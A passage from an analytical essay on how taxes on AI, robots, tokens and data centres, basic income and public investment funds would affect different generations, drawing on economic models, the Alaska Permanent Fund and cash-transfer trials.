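Tying the tax to unemployment is a bigger problem for later generations. Everyone in "Robots Are Us" stays employed and the harm comes through lower wages, so the tax would always be at its lowest rate. It would also collect least during the boom, when the winners in that model are easiest to tax. Most of the revenue would go immediately to people of working age, although new housing and infrastructure would also benefit people born later.

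A tax on data centres would fall on the equipment behind AI. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, also introduced in August 2026, that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for electricity used by data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as public land, affordable housing and hazardous waste clean-up. Some of this spending would benefit future generations, but none of it would replace the saving that is lost when wages fall.

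Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Her plans for the revenue, quoted by Common Dreams, include health care, unemployment insurance, a jobs guarantee and free education. Of these, education is the most likely to reach people who have not started work. It is also what lets later generations escape the loss in Rebelo and colleagues' model.

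Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text he released in June 2026, would impose a one-off tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Under the text, the government would hold 50 percent of a company's equity once the company had paid. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value each year, partly on payments to citizens.

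This is the only one of these bills that clearly keeps most of what it collects. The fund would hold its value as long as the shares returned at least 5 percent a year, and people not yet born could benefit from it. Like the 2012 levy on machines, this tax would not change how firms produce if investors believed it would happen only once. Korinek and Lockwood agree that an unexpected tax on existing capital does less damage than a continuing one, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear another. They prefer that governments acquire shares in ways that avoid this fear, such as buying them with tax revenue.

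### Objections to taxing automation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, pointed out in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) that "robot" has no firm definition. A token tax partly avoids this problem because companies already count tokens to bill their customers, as Casar argues in The American Prospect. But companies can change what counts as a token. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that this is why his bill taxes the higher of tokens and revenue.

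Other definitions are harder to defend. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, objects that Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. The amount of data a program handles is a poor measure of how many workers it replaces.

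*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on buying access to outside models could encourage firms to develop their own. The Casar bill covers firms that run openly available models themselves, but only if they use them to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to determine why a firm had adopted AI, which again raises the problem of definition.

ITIF's main concern is productivity. It cites research finding that robots accounted for a tenth of the growth in income per person in rich countries from 1993 to 2016. The loss of output in the illustration supports this objection. But the illustration begins with no taxes on either workers or machines, and real tax systems often favour machines. Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can write off equipment quickly and deduct the interest on loans used to buy it, the tax on a new investment can be negative. A robot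 tax that only cancelled such a subsidy would not waste output in the same way.

Advocates of robot taxes say that employers save payroll tax when they replace a worker. ITIF replies that research suggests workers bear the employer's share through lower wages. This does not address the point about write-offs, which ITIF wanted Congress to make permanent. ITIF also points out that American employment grew as fast as the labour force from 1850 to 2015, despite repeated waves of automation. This is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, but weaker evidence against "Robots Are Us", because everybody in its model keeps working.

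Relocation is a more serious threat to a robot tax than to the transfer scheme. The robot tax protects wages by making savers accept a return of 2. If they could earn 3 abroad without paying the tax, they would move ordinary machines out of the country as well as robots, until the machines left behind also returned 3. The wage would then fall to 0.222, its level without a policy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest international agreements or charges at the border like those used in carbon policy.

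*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes to collect the tax where people use AI instead of where the data centre is. The provider would add a percentage to the customer's bill, and the cloud company that supplies the computing power would check the amount and report it to the government. Moving the data centre would not reduce the tax, and countries without data centres would also receive revenue. A firm could still avoid the tax by moving the work itself to another country and importing the finished product, unless the government also taxed the AI used to make imports.

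## Basic income paid from current taxes or from a saved fund

A universal basic income funded by taxing automation goes to both young and old, whereas the grant in the 2015 companion model goes only to the young. In that model only the young save, so money given to the old adds nothing to capital.

### The same payment with and without a fund

In the illustration (ε = 1/3, s = 0.3, Θ rising from 2 to 3), a tax on retirees' capital income pays for a grant of 0.050 to the young. If the government instead splits the 0.050 equally between young and old, the young have 0.247 rather than 0.272 and save at most 0.074 rather than 0.082. If they also count on receiving 0.025 in retirement, they save only 0.066, slightly less than with no policy. The tax rate has to rise from 31 to about 38 percent because there is less capital to tax.

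The government could make the same payments from a fund. When robots improve, retirees gain 0.082. Suppose the government taxes them 0.075, pays out 0.050 immediately as a basic income and invests the remaining 0.025 in robots. One period later the robots return 0.075, so the government can pay another 0.050 and reinvest 0.025. It can repeat this indefinitely without another tax.

| | Savings of each young generation | Welfare of those who retire as robots improve | Welfare of all later generations |
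|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.067 | +12.9% | −7.8% |
| Grant to the young, from current taxes | 0.082 | +5.5% | +5.5% |
| Basic income, from current taxes | 0.066 | +9.4% | −1.7% |
| Basic income, from the fund | 0.068, plus 0.025 in the fund | +5.5% | +6.0% |

If the government pays the basic income from current taxes, later generations end up worse off than if robots had never improved. Paying it from the fund instead benefits everyone, because the first retirees give up consumption and the government keeps part of the money invested.

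Borrowing to set up the fund would not work. If the government borrowed 0.025 from the young, it would have to offer them the same return as robots, and the interest would use up everything the fund earned. The young would own bonds instead of robots, and the economy would have no more capital than before.

### A basic income in a model of the world economy

Three of the four economists who wrote "Robots Are Us" later tested a basic income in a much more detailed model. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions, each with people of every age from 0 to 100 and workers with low, middle or high skills. Firms can keep 2017 technology or switch to a newer one that relies more on machines and high-skilled workers. The economists project this newer technology to 2050 from American trends since 1980.

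American output in 2050 is 5.1 percent higher than it would be without automation. High-skilled wages are 28.8 percent higher and low-skilled wages 22.9 percent lower. Over their lifetimes, high-skilled Americans born in 2020 gain 24.2 percent and low-skilled Americans born that year lose 12.8 percent.

A shortage of capital does not cause these losses. Benzell and colleagues find that the mechanism from their earlier work is "relatively unimportant" here, and automation even increases the capital stock over time. American firms can draw on savings from around the world, and by 2050 China alone owns more than a third of the world's assets. Even when machines replace labour at ten times the historical rate, the average American worker born in 2020 gains 42 percent. This is significant evidence against the main prediction of "Robots Are Us", at least for a country that can attract foreign capital.

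The basic income has to compensate low-skilled workers of every generation. It comes on top of existing programmes and costs 1.9 percent of American output in 2025, 5.1 percent in 2050 and 3.9 percent in 2100. In 2050 each adult receives about $650 a month in 2017 dollars. The government borrows to pay for it until 2037 and then raises income tax by 10 to 14 percentage points for high-skilled workers and 3.5 to 5 points for middle-skilled workers. Government debt rises from 106 to 151 percent of output.

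With this policy, no generation of Americans in any skill group is worse off than without automation. Low-skilled workers born after 1990 roughly break even, and those born before 1980 gain 2 to 5 percent. High-skilled workers born in 1980 gain 4.7 percent instead of 8.7 percent, and those born in 2050 gain 4.5 percent instead of 24.2 percent. "Robots Are Us" describes this in its introduction as roughly halving the gain of the high-skilled, but the policy reduces the 2050 group's gain by about four-fifths.

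The economists chose the smallest payment that would achieve this. Their result shows that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but a larger basic income could leave some people worse off. The policy also covers only the United States, so it does not help Mexicans. Mexico's output in 2050 is 3.6 percent lower than it would be without automation, because capital moves to countries that automate.

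Debt helps in this model because the biggest winners are high-skilled people born later. Taxing from the start would place too much of the cost on workers close to retirement, who gain little. In the main simulation of "Robots Are Us", earlier generations gain and later ones lose, so borrowing would leave the losers to repay the debt. Borrowing would also use up savings that could have gone into equipment, as the purchase of old code does.

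The 2021 model also gives reason to doubt the tax that works well in the illustration. Interest rates fall from 6.0 percent in 2017 to 3.2 percent in 2050, which leaves less capital income to tax, and higher taxes drive investment out of the country. A corporate income tax would need a rate of nearly 100 percent to pay for the basic income. A tax on capital income would need a rate above 40 percent and would severely reduce American capital. A consumption tax combined with borrowing could work, but low-skilled workers would pay part of the tax, which would raise the necessary cost of the basic income by 1.5 to 2.5 percent of output.

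### When parents invest less in their children

Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, find large losses for later generations. In their model of the American economy, parents spend money on their children's skills and give them money when they become adults. The children then decide whether to go to college. Every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, which initially costs 18 percent of output. The government funds this with a labour income tax and must balance its budget in every period.

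The average marginal tax rate on labour income rises by 28.6 percentage points immediately and by another 6.1 points over time. People work and save less, and parents have less reason to pay for their children's skills because the rewards are heavily taxed. In the long run, capital falls by 26.9 percent, spending on children's skills by 11.5 percent, parents' gifts to their children by 32.2 percent and output by 19.9 percent. Inequality in after-tax income halves. Adults alive at the start lose 6.0 percent on average, although those with the lowest skills gain 1.7 percent. People born in the long run lose 22.3 percent.

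Daruich and Fernández disagree with the 2021 paper partly because the two studies make different comparisons. Benzell and colleagues compare an economy with automation and a basic income to one without automation, so the policy can share out the gains from new technology. Daruich and Fernández compare the same economy with and without a basic income, so there are no such gains to share. By the second comparison, high-skilled Americans lose in the 2021 model too.

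Daruich and Fernández also switch off parts of their model to find out what causes the losses.

| Version of the model | Adults when the policy starts | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Children's skills do not depend on parents' spending | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital and the interest rate stay fixed | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Both changes | +2.7% | −0.8% |

Nearly all of the long-run loss disappears in the last version, which is closest to the 2021 model. In that model, children always have the same skill level as their parents, and foreign savers can replace much of the missing capital. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a country can import capital when its own people save less, and whether higher taxes discourage parents from investing in their children.

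The choice of tax matters more than the size of the payment. In the full model, even an extra $100 a year makes both current adults and later generations slightly worse off. If a consumption tax pays for the basic income, every generation gains on average, but Daruich and Fernández attribute this gain to lower reliance on labour taxes, which a government could achieve without a basic income. Luduvice, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, also finds a welfare gain when a consumption tax pays for $1,000 a month, even though people work less. Parents in that model do not care about their children's welfare, so the model leaves out the effect on skills.

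Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. A basic income then does less harm to current adults but more harm to later generations, who have time to adjust to the risk in other ways. This is a harsh test because automation in the model makes jobs less secure without making the economy more productive. Their earlier abstract reported that older people gained from a basic income, so the result for that group is less certain than the loss for future generations, which appears in both versions of the paper.

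### Whether a basic income slows automation

In "The AI Layoff Trap", a basic income does not change how much firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that everyone receives the same payment whether or not they lose their job. The payment raises each firm's sales by a fixed amount, so the profit from automating one more task stays the same.

A basic income could even make the problem worse if higher profits attract new firms. With more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a basic income only alongside their automation tax. Payments only to displaced workers, by contrast, replace lost wages and so reduce the harm that each layoff does to other firms.

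Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation slightly. By the paper's formula, if workers received half of all profits in the earlier example with seven firms, the firms would automate about 64 percent of tasks instead of 65 percent. Public ownership of AI companies could spread their profits more widely, but this small effect suggests that dividends alone would hardly slow automation.

### Evidence from Alaska and from cash payments

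A 1976 constitutional amendment requires Alaska to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income into a public investment fund. The state can invest this principal but not spend it. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund had paid out $51.4 billion by the end of 2025 and kept $63.1 billion of its returns for future generations. Each year, the state can withdraw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. The fund has earned 8.8 percent a year over 42 years, above its target of about 7.8 percent, which would cover inflation and a 5 percent withdrawal.

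The fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). But the legislature had not set aside the estimated $1.5 billion needed that year to protect the principal from inflation. The money stayed in a separate earnings reserve. The fund's chair warns in *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* that legislators can spend this reserve by a simple majority vote.

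The dividend has been less secure than the fund. The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, and the governor had proposed about $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The newspaper put the expected cost of the 2025 dividend at $685 million, which is about 18 percent of that year's withdrawal from the fund and left the rest available for state services.

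Alaska shows that a fund can survive for generations under a constitutional rule, even when politicians disagree about how to spend its income. But the fund's money came from oil and minerals, so it provides little evidence of how people would respond to a tax on their savings.

Trials of cash payments provide better evidence about work. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In the first results, released in 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. Daruich and Fernández check their model against studies of lottery winners, which find that people earn less after receiving money. American winners earn about $2.34 less a year for every $100 they win.

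People in a trial do not pay the taxes that a national programme would need. Daruich and Fernández simulate this difference by giving a basic income to a single generation. If nobody pays for it, parents spend 6.7 percent more on their children's skills and give them 57 percent more money. If that generation pays for it through taxes, parents spend 3.2 percent less on skills and give 49 percent less money. A trial can therefore show benefits for children even if the national policy would harm them. Neither a three-year trial nor Alaska's dividend can show how a tax-funded basic income would affect people not yet born.

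### Public funds and accounts for newborns

The largest current proposal is Senator Sanders's bill for a fund that would hold a 50 percent stake in the biggest AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay, puts the fund's size at $7 trillion. Spending 5 percent a year would provide $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. That is close to Alaska's dividend but far below the $7,800 a year per adult in 2050 in the 2021 simulation. The bill would also fund housing and other public needs, as Roll Call reports, so the payments would be smaller. The bill was still a proposal in October 2026.

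Transferring shares to the government requires no borrowing, but it does not create new capital either. It adds to national saving only if the former owners spend less as a result. The retirees in the illustration would have spent everything, so all the money the fund keeps is extra saving. Founders of AI companies may never spend most of their wealth, in which case taking half their shares would change who owns the capital without adding much to it. Later generations could still benefit from the dividends.

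Cameron argues that technology companies are poorly suited to a sovereign wealth fund because they differ from the industries that usually finance one. A fund made up of AI shares would be riskier than Alaska's, which also holds bonds, property and other assets. However, AI shares might do especially well if AI replaced many workers, which is when people would most need the payments.

*US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reports that senior American officials have also considered taking stakes in AI companies and sharing the proceeds with the public. If the government bought the stakes without raising taxes or cutting other spending, it would have to borrow, and the purchase itself would add nothing to national saving. The public would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt, and taxpayers would bear the loss if they earned less.

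The British MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth it creates (Byrne, *A Piece of the Machine*, 2026). Unlike a fund that buys existing shares, it could pay directly for new capital. But it would add to national saving only if the money came from taxes or lower spending, since borrowing could divert savings from other investments.

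A US tax law passed in July 2025 created investment accounts for newborns. The federal government deposits $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money generally stays invested until the child turns 18. Because the government runs a deficit, it in effect borrows to make these deposits, and the children may later pay taxes to service the debt. The accounts add to national saving only if families contribute money they would otherwise have spent. Children born after 2028 will not receive the deposit unless Congress extends the programme.
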